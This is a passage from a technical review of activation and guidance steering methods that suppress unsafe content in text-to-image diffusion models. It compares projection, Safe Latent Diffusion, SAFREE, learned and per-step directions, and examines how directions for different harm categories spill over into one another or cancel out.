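CASteer acts on the cross-attention layers, where the denoising network takes in information from the prompt. For each small patch of the image, each layer produces a list of numbers that carries the prompt's meaning to that patch. Gaintseva and colleagues record these lists for pairs of prompts with and without the concept (210 pairs for something abstract like nudity). They average the lists over patches and subtract the averages without the concept from those with it, which gives a direction pointing towards the unwanted content.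 They do this separately for each layer and each denoising step, and rescale each direction to length 1 to get u.

To measure how much of an activation h lies along u, one multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. This is the dot product, written u·h. Projection subtracts that part of the activation:

new h = h − k × (u·h) × u

At k = 1, nothing is left along u. Clipped projection makes the same change, but only when the dot product is positive:

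new h = h − k × max(u·h, 0) × u

Suppose u is (1, 0), so the first entry of an activation measures violence and the second measures everything else. A patch from a street fight has the activation (4, 3). Its dot product with u is 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4, so projection subtracts (4, 0) and leaves (0, 3). The table also includes a patch from a street market, which has no component along u, and a patch from a picture of a sleeping cat, which has a negative component. For addition, the safety direction is (−1, 0) and the steering strength is 3.

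| Operation | Street fight (4, 3) | Street market (0, 3) | Sleeping cat (−2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (1, 3) | (−3, 3) | (−5, 3) |
| Projection, k = 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Projection, k = 2 | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Clipped projection, k = 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| Clipped projection, k = 2 | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) |

Addition leaves some violence in the fight and changes both harmless patches, the market and the cat. Projection doesn't change the market but still changes the cat, and clipped projection changes neither.

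Gaintseva and colleagues use k = 2, which reverses the activation's component along the direction instead of removing it. They chose this value because such a reflection preserves the activation's length. For example, (4, 3) and (−4, 3) both have length 5. They also found that smaller values suppress the concept less. Without clipping, the reflection also reverses negative components, so it moves the sleeping cat from −2 to +2, onto the violent side.

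The results suggest that clipping helps a little. On I2P, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts (including feet and bellies) in images from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12 with unclipped projection and 7 with clipped projection. On everyday captions, the CLIP score, on a scale of 100, was 31.3 for the unmodified model, 30.7 with unclipped projection and 31.1 with clipped projection. Clipping made a larger difference when the directions for all seven I2P categories were averaged into one. On hate prompts, the unsafe rate was 44.2% for the unmodified model, 35.5% with unclipped projection of the averaged direction and 29.0% with clipped projection.

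Projection, unlike addition, assumes that a dot product of zero means "none of the concept". Gaintseva and colleagues checked this for the cartoon dog Snoopy in one layer. The dot products were high on the patches that formed Snoopy, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu and of an ordinary dog. But the assumption may not hold for every concept and layer. In the invented example used earlier to explain averaging, the unsafe prompts had first entries of 1, 2 and 0, the safe ones had 4, 6 and 2, and the direction towards unsafe content was (−1, 0). Every dot product there is zero or negative, so clipped projection would leave all the unsafe prompts unchanged, while addition would work. Measuring activations from the average harmless activation instead of from zero would avoid the problem.

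If each layer uses the same direction at every denoising step, an engineer can build unclipped projection into the model's weights, so it adds no generation time. Clipped projection can't be built in this way, because the model has to check the sign of each dot product as it runs. Building a direction into the weights has the same drawback as erasure, which is that the change applies to every request.

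### Guiding the noise estimate away from a concept

Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the activations alone and changes the noise estimate that the model makes at each denoising step. It starts from ordinary guidance and subtracts a safety term g:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt − g)

The safety term is a keyword direction multiplied by a factor m:

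g = m × (estimate with unsafe text − estimate without prompt)

Schramowski and colleagues set m separately for each entry of the noise estimate. They first calculate the difference D between the estimate with the prompt and the estimate with the unsafe text. Then

m = min(1, S × |D|) where D is below a threshold, and m = 0 elsewhere

(The paper's printed formula has "max" instead of "min", but according to its explanation, the factor cannot exceed 1.) S is between 200 and 5,000. At S = 1,000, a difference of 0.001 is enough to bring m to its limit, so in practice m is close to an on-off switch for each entry.

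The threshold is meant to confine the correction to entries where the prompt pulls the image towards the unsafe text, but it does so only roughly. Because D keeps its sign, an entry passes whether the prompt's estimate is far below the unsafe one or nearly equal to it. If positive and negative differences are equally common for a harmless prompt, about half the entries pass even at a threshold of zero. The correction therefore still pushes an image of a bowl of fruit away from "hate, harassment, violence", although the effect may be hard to see. The weakest setting raised FID on everyday captions from 14.4 to 15.8.

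The method applies no correction during a warm-up period, so the overall composition can form as the user asked. It also uses momentum, which adds part of a running average of earlier corrections to the current one. This strengthens the correction for entries that repeatedly need it. The average builds up even during the warm-up, so an image that starts out unsafe gets a strong correction as soon as the warm-up ends.

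| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold | S | Share of running average added | Unsafe rate on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 9% |

According to Schramowski and colleagues, the weak setting usually removes superficial splashes of blood but not severe injuries. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings add progressively more clothing, up to something like a dress.

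At the maximum setting, nearly every entry probably passes the threshold, and m is close to 1 throughout. The estimate without a prompt then cancels inside the brackets, leaving

guided estimate ≈ estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate with unsafe text)

plus momentum. This is almost the same as a negative prompt, a common feature of image generators in which the unwanted text takes the place of the empty prompt in ordinary guidance. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that the two often change images by similar amounts. Negative prompting was less effective, though, leaving 18% of images unsafe compared with 9%.

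### Removing a subspace

A category like sexual content may need more than one direction. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) removes several at once from the encoded prompt. Xiang and colleagues therefore call it a text-space safeguard, in contrast to Safe Latent Diffusion, which works on the unfinished image.

The operator starts with a list of phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and all the points that one can reach by combining these vectors form a subspace. Two vectors span a plane, for example, and three span a three-dimensional space. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix C, then

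P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

gives the part of any vector that lies within the subspace, and subtracting it leaves (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix. With a single phrase whose vector has length 1, this is the same as projection at k = 1.

SAFREE applies the operation only to selected tokens of the prompt:

1. It removes one token at a time, averages the encodings of the others, and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace.
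2. If leaving out a token gives a distance more than 1% above the average for the other tokens, that token was pulling the prompt towards the subspace, so SAFREE marks it.
3. It replaces each marked token's encoding h with Q(I − P)h. Q is a second projection, into the space spanned by the user's own prompt, which keeps the result close to something the generator can interpret. Q can also restore a little of what the first projection removed.
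4. It compares the original prompt with its projected version and uses the edited prompt for more denoising steps when they differ more.

The last step uses the formula

number of steps = 10 × sigmoid(1 − cosine similarity)

rounded to a whole number. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(0) is 0.5. A prompt that the projection barely changes therefore gets 5 steps with the edited encoding, and a prompt with a cosine similarity of zero gets 7. This is a narrow range for a mechanism intended to leave harmless prompts alone. The marking rule is relative as well, since it compares each token with the rest of the same prompt, so a harmless prompt can also have marked tokens. What protects it is mainly that harmless words should have little in the unsafe subspace to remove.

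Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity. The unsafe rate fell from 98.7% to 38.4% on the P4D set and from 95.7% to 58.5% on MMA-Diffusion. Much of the benefit seems to come from finding the right tokens rather than from the projection. Replacing the tokens SAFREE marked with blanks gave rates of 43.0% on P4D and 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion, while projection alone gave 41.7% and 59.7%. Projection produced slightly better images than blanking, with an FID of 36.5 compared with 37.6.

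The SAFREE paper also tests the method on video generators and reports results by category, with GPT-4o as the judge. For CogVideoX-5B, the unsafe rate fell from 75.8% to 30.3% on sexual prompts and from 80.1% to 59.0% on violent ones, but only from 73.3% to 64.4% on racist ones. The percentages imply 45 racism prompts, so the last drop is a difference of four videos. A short list of phrases probably covers nudity better than racism, which often depends on what a scene means.

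### Learning a shift that depends on the input

Addition and projection assume that one straight direction leads from unsafe activations to safe ones. Chrabąszcz and colleagues dispute this, partly on the strength of their artificial examples in which no single shift could work. Their alternative, Conditioned Activation Transport, replaces the fixed direction with a small neural network:

new h = h + α × gate(a) × N(a)

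Here a is the average activation over all tokens, N(a) is the shift the network calculates from a, and the gate is 1 or 0. The network has one hidden layer and initially outputs a shift of zero, so training begins from an unmodified generator. The method steers only the second half of the model's layers because steering the early ones ruined the images.

Two things protect harmless inputs. The first is a penalty during training. For each safe-unsafe pair, the network minimizes

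‖safe − (unsafe + N(unsafe))‖ + λ × ‖N(safe)‖

The first term measures how far the shifted unsafe activation is from its safe counterpart. The second measures how much the network moves an activation that was already safe, and λ weights this term. A fixed direction can't keep both terms small, because it moves safe and unsafe activations equally.

The second protection is the gate, which switches steering on only when the activation is close enough to the unsafe examples:

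distance² = (a − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − c)

c is the center of the unsafe activations, and Σ describes how widely they spread in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step of a given size as shorter in directions where the unsafe examples vary a lot. The gate opens inside an ellipsoid that contains, for example, 95% of them. Since an activation has more entries than there are unsafe examples, Σ can't be estimated reliably in the usual way, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a stabilized estimate. An older gate uses a box instead, and opens when every entry falls within the range typical of unsafe activations.

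They compared their method with the average difference and with two other linear methods. Linear-ACT scales each entry separately and then shifts it, and the affine map can also mix entries. The table shows the best setting they report for each method, with CLIP scores on everyday captions.

| Method | Z-Image: unsafe rate | Z-Image: CLIP | Infinity: unsafe rate | Infinity: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
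| None | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Average difference | 9.57% | 0.34 | 12.17% | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.61% | 0.22 | 2.61% | 0.16 |
| Affine map | 8.70% | 0.25 | 3.48% | 0.10 |
| Neural network, no penalty | 9.13% | 0.34 | 11.30% | 0.25 |
| Neural network with penalty | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that safety in image generators is too complex for a single linear direction. Their evidence for this on Z-Image is thin. They held back a tenth of their 2,300 pairs for testing, and the reported percentages match a test set of 230 prompts, so plain addition left 22 unsafe images and the neural network left 16. The six-image gap could easily be due to chance, and the network's CLIP score was slightly lower. They also picked the best of several settings for each method, and their own method had twice as many variants to pick from because they tried it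 with and without the penalty.

The case for the network over addition is stronger on Infinity, where the network left 11 unsafe images and addition left 28 at the same CLIP score. This difference is harder to attribute to chance. The separate test on sexual content is too small to settle the question for either generator. The most defensible reading is that addition is clearly worse than the network on Infinity and nearly as good on the other generator.

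The proposed gate seems to contribute little to the best results. The best setting on Z-Image used no gate, and the best one on Infinity used the older box. With the distance gate on Z-Image, the network left 34.78% of images unsafe, slightly more than with no steering, which suggests the gate almost never opened. On Infinity, the same gate left 10.00% unsafe at a CLIP score of 0.30, and both figures were worse than with the box.

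The penalty had a much larger effect. On Infinity with the box gate, adding the penalty reduced the unsafe rate from 22.61% to 4.78% and raised the CLIP score from 0.27 to 0.32. An engineer with a limited budget should probably add the penalty before the gate.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues say that steering the text encoder and the image-producing part together works best, but their results support this for only one of the two generators. On Infinity, steering both parts left 4.78% of images unsafe, while steering either part alone left at least 30% unsafe. On Z-Image, the results favor the simpler option of steering the text encoder alone, which left 2.17% unsafe, compared with 6.96% for both parts, and had a CLIP score of 0.32 instead of 0.33. Steering only the image-producing part of Z-Image had no useful effect, leaving 35.65% unsafe.

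### Recomputing the direction at every step

*Steering Fields* (Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the fixed direction, but without training a network. It works with flow models such as FLUX1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which at each step predict a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the unfinished image should change. The method obtains three velocities for the same unfinished image: one for the user's prompt, one for a safe concept and one for an unsafe concept. For nudity, the safe concept is the average encoding of 50 prompts about clothed people, and the unsafe concept is the average encoding of 50 prompts about nude people.

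The new velocity should be close to the prompt's, close to the safe one and far from the unsafe one. Facchiano and colleagues express this as a cost to minimize:

cost(v) = ‖v − v(prompt)‖² + p × ‖v − v(safe)‖² − q × ‖v − v(unsafe)‖²

As long as 1 + p − q is positive, there is a single best answer:

new v = v(prompt) + A × (v(safe) − v(prompt)) − R × (v(unsafe) − v(prompt))

The attraction A equals p / (1 + p − q), and the repulsion R equals q / (1 + p − q). With p = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, A is two thirds and R is one third.

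When A and R are equal, the prompt's velocity cancels out of the correction and the rule becomes

new v = v(prompt) + A × (v(safe) − v(unsafe))

This looks like ordinary addition, except that the model recalculates the direction for each picture and each step. When A and R are equal, the picture doesn't change in places where the safe and unsafe concepts give the same velocity, as they might in the sky of a landscape. When A and R differ, some correction remains even where the two concepts agree, so a landscape with no people in it would drift slightly towards or away from pictures of people.

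Facchiano and colleagues tested the method for safety only on nudity. On Ring-a-Bell, a set of 79 prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the share of FLUX1 images flagged by NudeNet fell from 70.7% to 37.3%, compared with 41.9% for the retraining method ESD. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Steering Fields reduced the rate from 47.3% to 29.0%, and SAFREE reduced it to 36.1%. These are clear improvements, but NudeNet still flagged more than a quarter of the images from each model.

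They attribute the improvement to updating the direction during generation. Their main comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include a fixed steering vector. It also omits Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2022 method that also recalculates its direction at every step. The explicit safe target could be just as important, since it gives the generator something to draw in place of the nude figure. The method needs an extra velocity prediction for each concept at every step, and an engineer has to tune the strengths by hand for each application.

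### When the unsafe rate falls because the images are ruined

Linear-ACT, the linear method mentioned earlier, brought Infinity's unsafe rate to zero by turning its pictures into noise. Adding the distance gate raised the CLIP score from 0.07 to 0.16 and the unsafe rate to 2.61%. With the box gate, the CLIP score was 0.25 and the unsafe rate was 13.48%. The unsafe rate rose as the pictures became more recognizable, so much of the apparent safety must have come from damage to the pictures.

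Milder damage is harder to spot because the pictures still look like pictures. The random-vector control that Poppi and colleagues ran, described earlier for Qwen-Image, helps reveal it. The table compares this control with the native direction on all four of their image generators. The unsafe rates are on I2P, and the CLIP scores in brackets are on harmless captions.

| Generator | No steering | Random vector | Native direction |
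|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% (0.319) | 28.1% (0.313) | 8.5% (0.306) |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% (0.309) | 29.9% (0.306) | 9.6% (0.296) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% (0.332) | 22.2% (0.279) | 16.3% (0.318) |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% (0.319) | 17.1% (0.274) | 9.1% (0.288) |

On the two Flux models, the random vector did almost nothing, so the large drop from the native direction must depend on where that direction points. On Z-Image-Turbo, the random vector cut the unsafe rate from 30.4% to 17.1%, more than half of the reduction the native direction achieved. On the adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts, it cut the same model's rate from 39.9% to 14.3%. The native direction still worked better on both Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, removing more unsafe content with less harm to the CLIP score. But any vector of that size might have produced much of the drop on Z-Image-Turbo, so reporting only the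 fall in the unsafe rate could overstate the effect of the direction itself.

A stricter control would adjust the random vector's strength until it lowered the CLIP score as much as the safety direction does, then compare unsafe rates. This control matters even more for category directions than for global ones. If a violence direction lowers the unsafe rate on hate prompts by ten points, the cause may be leakage between the two categories or the same general damage that a random vector does.

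## How directions for different categories affect one another

Steering away from one category can also suppress another that the operator wants to permit, or increase one that the operator wants to block. When an operator applies several directions together, they may partly cancel each other out, suppressing each category less than its own direction would alone.

### The three effects in two dimensions

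Suppose a generator has the following three directions, each of length 1 and pointing from unsafe content towards safe content. The numbers are invented. The last column gives each direction's dot product with the sexual-content direction, which measures how far that direction moves a picture away from sexual content.

| Direction | Vector | Movement away from sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | (1, 0) | 1 |
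| Violence | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Hate | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 |

Steering away from violence also moves the picture 0.6 away from sexual content. Steering away from hate moves it 0.6 towards sexual content.

Adding the sexual-content and hate directions gives (0.4, 0.8). This moves the picture away from sexual content by only 0.4 instead of 1, so the hate direction has canceled 60% of the effect. The sexual-content direction reduces the movement away from hate by the same amount.

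Cancellation is easy to confuse with dilution, which happens when an operator averages directions instead of adding them. Adding the sexual-content direction (1, 0) to an unrelated direction (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has the full effect on both categories. Averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), which has half the effect on each, and doubling the steering strength fixes this. Correcting the cancellation in the earlier example requires a multiplier of 2.5, which gives (1, 2). That is a much larger change to the image than the (1, 1) required for two unrelated directions, and larger changes tend to damage images.

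### Steering with the wrong keywords

Xiang and colleagues made the most direct measurements of these effects. They took 500 sexual prompts and 500 violence prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark written for video generators, and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Safe Latent Diffusion. They varied the keywords that the method steered away from, so some runs steered sexual prompts away from "hate", for instance. They graded the images from sexual prompts with NudeNet and those from violence prompts with Q16.

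| Keywords steered away from | Unsafe rate on sexual prompts | Unsafe rate on violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

All three effects seem to appear here. Sexual keywords halve the unsafe rate on violence prompts. Hate keywords raise the unsafe rate on sexual prompts by 5.2 points. Using keywords from all seven categories leaves 48.8% of the images from sexual prompts unsafe, compared with 3.2% for sexual keywords alone. The evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others.

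### Suppressing a category that nobody targeted

The most consistent effect is unintended suppression of other categories. Every set of keywords for a category other than violence lowered the unsafe rate on violence prompts, by 18 to 34 points. A news archive that used this method to block pornography might also lose many of its war pictures.

Overlapping keywords could explain part of this. In the default list of twenty keywords, "blood" and "bodily fluids" appear close to "sexual" and "nudity", and "weapons" and "brutality" come after "illegal activity". Xiang and colleagues don't specify which keyword belongs to which category, so "blood" may have been among the sexual keywords.

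They also ran the test with only the category names as keywords, which removes that overlap. The unsafe rate on violence prompts was then 34.6% with "hate" or "illegal activity" and 34.8% with "sexual content". Three such different ideas are unlikely to be equally related to violence, so it is more likely that Safe Latent Diffusion, at the strong setting they used, makes pictures tamer or less distinct whatever the keyword, much as a random vector did on some generators. A harmless keyword such as "furniture" would have tested this, but their tables don't include one.

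A third set of keywords had six per category. Its hate keywords ("racism", "slur" and so on) cut the unsafe rate on violence prompts to 20.4%, although none of them refers to physical violence. Perhaps a longer list of unpleasant words suppresses unpleasant images in general more strongly.

The next table shows how much of the original unsafe content remained in each setting, calculated from the published rates. A perfectly selective method would leave 0% of the target category and 100% of the other. SAFREE is the method that removes a subspace from the encoded prompt.

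| Setting | Sexual keywords: sexual content left | Sexual keywords: violence left | Violence keywords: violence left | Violence keywords: sexual content left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default keywords | 5% | 50% | 12% | 88% |
| Category names only | 18% | 66% | 23% | 49% |
| Six keywords per category | 4% | 47% | 11% | 87% |
| SAFREE | 49% | 66% | 42% | 102% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 15% | 67% | 46% | 79% |

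In four of the five settings, violence keywords left most of the sexual content in place, while sexual keywords removed between a third and a half of the violence. The choice of detectors could explain some of this difference, because Q16 would detect that a picture had become much tamer even if it showed just as much skin, while NudeNet would not. These results alone therefore don't establish that a violence direction is more selective than a sexual one.

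### Training on nudity alone

Spillover is even broader when researchers train a model's weights. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model generates images, a separate model scores how well each one matches its prompt, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. If the prompt looks unsafe, the method first shifts the prompt's encoding along a safety direction, so that a safe version of the scene scores highly. The direction is used only in scoring, so the trained model needs no steering when it generates images.

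The training prompts included 7,100 harmless ones and more than 1,900 unsafe ones, all of them about nudity. Kumar and colleagues then used Q16 to measure unsafe rates on all seven I2P categories.

| I2P category | Before training | After training | After training without safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% |
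| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% |

Training against nudity also cut generated violence by almost two thirds and self-harm by about as much, which Kumar and colleagues present as successful generalization. *ForceForget* (2026) takes a similar view, training a model to erase nudity and violence and then testing whether other unsafe concepts disappear too. An operator who permits violence would consider the drop in violence leakage.

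The last column suggests that the safe phrases are one cause of the drops in other categories. In the main version, the direction runs from descriptions of nudity to phrases such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo". A wholesome photo contains no nudity, but it also contains no corpses or drugs, so moving toward it suppresses all of these. In the variant without the safe phrases, harassment and illegal activity hardly changed, and the other categories fell by less. That variant also removed nudity more effectively, with NudeNet detecting 15 exposed body parts across the benchmark, compared with 31 for the main version. So removing nudity doesn't have to remove everything else, and the choice of safe counterpart probably matters a great deal. An operator who wants a selective direction should contrast "a nude person" with "a clothed person" and avoid general words like "safe" or "appropriate".

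The size of the spillover is still uncertain, because some of the drop in "violence" that Q16 measured may reflect less nudity in the images generated from violence prompts. The training also changed harmless pictures, raising FID on everyday captions from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own generated images.

### Whether suppressing hate increases sexual content

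Xiang and colleagues claim that suppressing one category can make another worse. As evidence, they cite the rise from 67.2% to 72.4% on sexual prompts when the method steers away from "hate". They also list the 64.6% for illegal activity as an increase, but it is below the rate without steering.

The rise is 26 more unsafe images out of 500. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −0.5 to +10.9 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. But both runs used the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive. In that comparison, the rise would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if no more than about 175 images changed label, counting changes in both directions, but the paper doesn't report that count. The result is also the only increase among six mismatched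 comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look unusual by luck.

The repeats give mixed support:

| Setting | Sexual prompts, no steering | Sexual prompts, steered away from hate |
|---|---|---|
| Default keywords | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| Category names only | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Six keywords per category | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 50.2% |

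The run with category names is hardly a separate test, because the default list seems to contain only the word "hate" for this category and both runs gave exactly the same rate on violence prompts. SAFREE is a better repeat because it works differently. However, all the runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 share one unsteered baseline of 67.2%. If that baseline was low by chance, each of the other runs would look like an increase.

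The increase disappears with six hate keywords, and also on Stable Diffusion 3. The Stable Diffusion 3 result is weak evidence against the effect, because its interval of about −7 to +5 points includes an increase of the original size.

Suppressing the word "hate" may well increase nudity slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One possible reason is that the opposite of "hate" might be something like "love", which could bring more couples and bare skin into a picture. Adding words such as "racism" and "discrimination" would weaken that association, which fits the result with six keywords, but nobody has tested this explanation. The evidence is too limited to conclude that suppressing one category generally increases another.

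### Combining several categories

The loss from combining categories is much better established. With the default keywords, 16 of the 500 images from sexual prompts were unsafe when the method steered away from sexual content alone, compared with 244 when it steered away from all seven categories. A loss also appeared in every repeat.

| Setting | Sexual keywords only | Hate and sexual keywords | All seven categories |
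|---|---|---|---|
| Default keywords | 3.2% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| Category names only | 12.2% | 18.6% | 42.9% |
| Six keywords per category | 2.8% | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 32.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 7.8% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Violence prompts lost much less protection. With the default keywords, the unsafe rate rose from 6.2% using violence keywords alone to 13.6% using all seven categories. On Stable Diffusion 3, it rose only from 22.8% to 24.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

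Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss to directions cancelling one another, and they offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a set of plots that show the category directions as arrows, some of which point in opposite directions. They made the plots by reducing each direction from thousands of numbers to three with principal component analysis, which keeps the dimensions where the directions vary most. The standard form of this analysis first subtracts the average of all the directions. If they used it, the arrows in each plot must sum to zero, so some would point in conflicting directions even if all the original directions were similar.

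Their second piece of evidence is a number they call the category-wise directional retention ratio. It is meant to measure how much of one category's direction survives in the combined direction at each denoising step:

retention ratio = (g(all) · g(category)) / (‖g(all)‖ × ‖g(category)‖)

Here g(all) is the combined direction and g(category) is the direction for one category. The ratio, which the paper builds up in three steps, simplifies to the cosine similarity between the two directions. It is 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they oppose each other. For the invented sexual-content and hate directions, the combined direction is (0.4, 0.8), and the ratio for each category is 0.45.

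On sexual prompts, the sexual direction had a noticeably lower ratio than the other categories plotted, and the ratios changed from step to step. This fits the poor results on those prompts, but a low ratio can occur without conflict between directions. Two unrelated directions of equal length each have a ratio of 0.71 with their sum, and seven such directions each have a ratio of only 0.38, even though the sum suppresses every category at full strength. The color scale of the main plot runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that none of the categories shown opposed the combined direction.

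A simpler explanation is that combining categories in Safe Latent Diffusion dilutes the keywords about sex. The method computes its safety term from one text containing all the keywords, so it never adds the category directions together. Only a few of the twenty default keywords concern sex, while many concern violence, harm or cruelty, so the combined text probably describes a violent picture much better than a nude one. That would also explain why violence prompts lost so little. Dilution of this kind would depend on the wording, and the results do vary with it. Suppressing all seven categories left 48.8% of images unsafe with the default keywords and 25.8% with six keywords per category.

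Cancellation is an even less likely explanation for SAFREE. A subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite, so two opposing directions can't cancel when SAFREE removes the whole subspace. Adding phrases enlarges the subspace, so the projection should remove everything it removed before and more. A more likely cause is SAFREE's rule for choosing which tokens to edit, since a sexual word may stand out less from the rest of the prompt when the unsafe subspace also covers theft, suicide and insults.

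In their work on example-based guidance, Kil and colleagues also compared erasing one I2P category at a time with erasing all seven together. Their safety rate is the share of images that a vision-language judge rated safe or only partly unsafe, so ruined images count as failures. SAFREE's average fell from 54.5% with one category at a time to 41.9% with all seven. They attribute the drop largely to ruined images, as one would expect from removing a larger subspace. On sexual prompts, SAFREE did about as well with all seven categories (85.0%) as with one (83.3%), whereas Xiang and colleagues found a large loss.

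Kil and colleagues found that combining the categories raised the average rate from 39.5% to 44.3% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting. The rate fell for sexual content and violence but rose for self-harm, shocking images and harassment. They used 60 prompts per category, so one image changes a category's rate by 1.7 points, and small changes mean little. They suggest that combining related categories can also help, because a self-harm direction may catch something in a violent scene that the violence direction misses.

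Two other methods combine vectors rather than keywords, and their results also suggest that the loss depends on how the directions are combined. Poppi and colleagues found that the direction for the matching category usually suppressed unsafe content most, while weighting every category equally had a more moderate effect, as dilution alone would predict. *SHIFT* adds seven category directions, each with its own gate, so that only the relevant ones should act on a given prompt. On the generator Flux.1-schnell, this reduced the unsafe rate by more than half in every I2P category, and from 40.6% to 14.0% overall. Combining directions can therefore work, but joining all the keywords into one text is a poor way to do it. To avoid the loss, Xiang and colleagues apply only the category that best matches the picture at each step.

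### What a test of selectivity needs

A proper test would suppress each category in turn and measure unsafe content in every category. The results form a table with a row for each suppressed category and a column for each measured category. If the directions are selective, unsafe content decreases on the diagonal, where the suppressed and measured categories match, and stays the same elsewhere.

Tan, Cai and Asif (2026) produced a table like this for celebrities in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*. At each step, their method uses a separate model such as CLIP, rather than a stored direction, to check an estimate of the finished picture. If the unwanted person is detected, the method adjusts the picture to make that person less recognizable. They suppressed ten celebrities one at a time, including Elon Musk and Tom Cruise, and generated pictures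 of all ten each time. They then used a second CLIP model to measure how recognizable each person was.

The suppressed person became much harder to recognize, while the other nine remained recognizable. Tan and colleagues also suppressed several people at once, up to 18 out of 20, and report that the rest were preserved. They publish these results only as colored grids without numbers, and each square represents ten images, so only large effects are visible.

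Celebrities are an easy case because Tan and colleagues chose people whom CLIP recognizes well, each prompt named one person, and a picture of Taylor Swift doesn't usually also show Jeff Bezos. Harm categories overlap far more. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled about 8,000 generated images for nudity, violence and horror. The percentages of images with each label add up to 48.5%, but only 42.3% of the images had any label, so between 3% and 6% of all images must have had more than one. When a nudity direction changes one of those images, it may unavoidably reduce the violence too. Tests should therefore report results for images in one category separately from results for images in several.

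The judge also has to score each category separately, which rules out Q16 and NudeNet. If a violence direction turns a bloody racist attack into a bloodless one, the judge should record that the violence is gone and the racism remains. Chen and colleagues chose a model that answers questions about images, partly because they could specify each category in words. In a test on about 40 images per category, Kil and colleagues' own judge agreed with human raters on 93% of images for sexual content and 90% for violence, but on only 79% for hate and 70% for harassment. Errors of that size could easily hide a leakage of five or ten points into harassment, so a study would need human raters for at least part of the table.

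To test whether permitted content survives when another category is suppressed, the judge has to check that the permitted content is present and that the picture still matches its prompt. Suppose a medical site blocks hate but permits nudity. When it steers an anatomy prompt away from hate, the body should still be nude. A clothed or blurred figure counts as a failure, even though it would do well on ordinary safety scores.

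Steering strength probably matters too. Chen and colleagues measured something similar within a single category by comparing how much each method removed genitals, breasts and buttocks with how much it removed feet, armpits and bellies. Safe Latent Diffusion became less precise as it became stronger, with the difference falling from 12 percentage points at the medium setting to 6 at the strong setting and 4 at the maximum. Two category directions are therefore comparable only at strengths that suppress their own targets equally well. The comparison should also include a random vector or harmless keyword as a control.

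Detecting a rise from 67.2% to 72.4% with 80% reliability takes about 1,200 images per condition if the runs are independent. Using the same prompts and starting noise for every direction would reduce that number, and generating several images per prompt would show whether the effect depends on the noise.

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that runs this full test on harm categories. Chen and colleagues compared 13 erasure methods on nudity, violence and horror, but they scored each method only on the category it was meant to erase. The earlier *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested whether erasing one keyword suppresses related keywords, but only within the same category. Xiang and colleagues came closest. They suppressed four categories individually and tested two, but neither of their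 detectors can separate the categories, and they didn't check whether the permitted content survived.

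## Making each direction specific to its category

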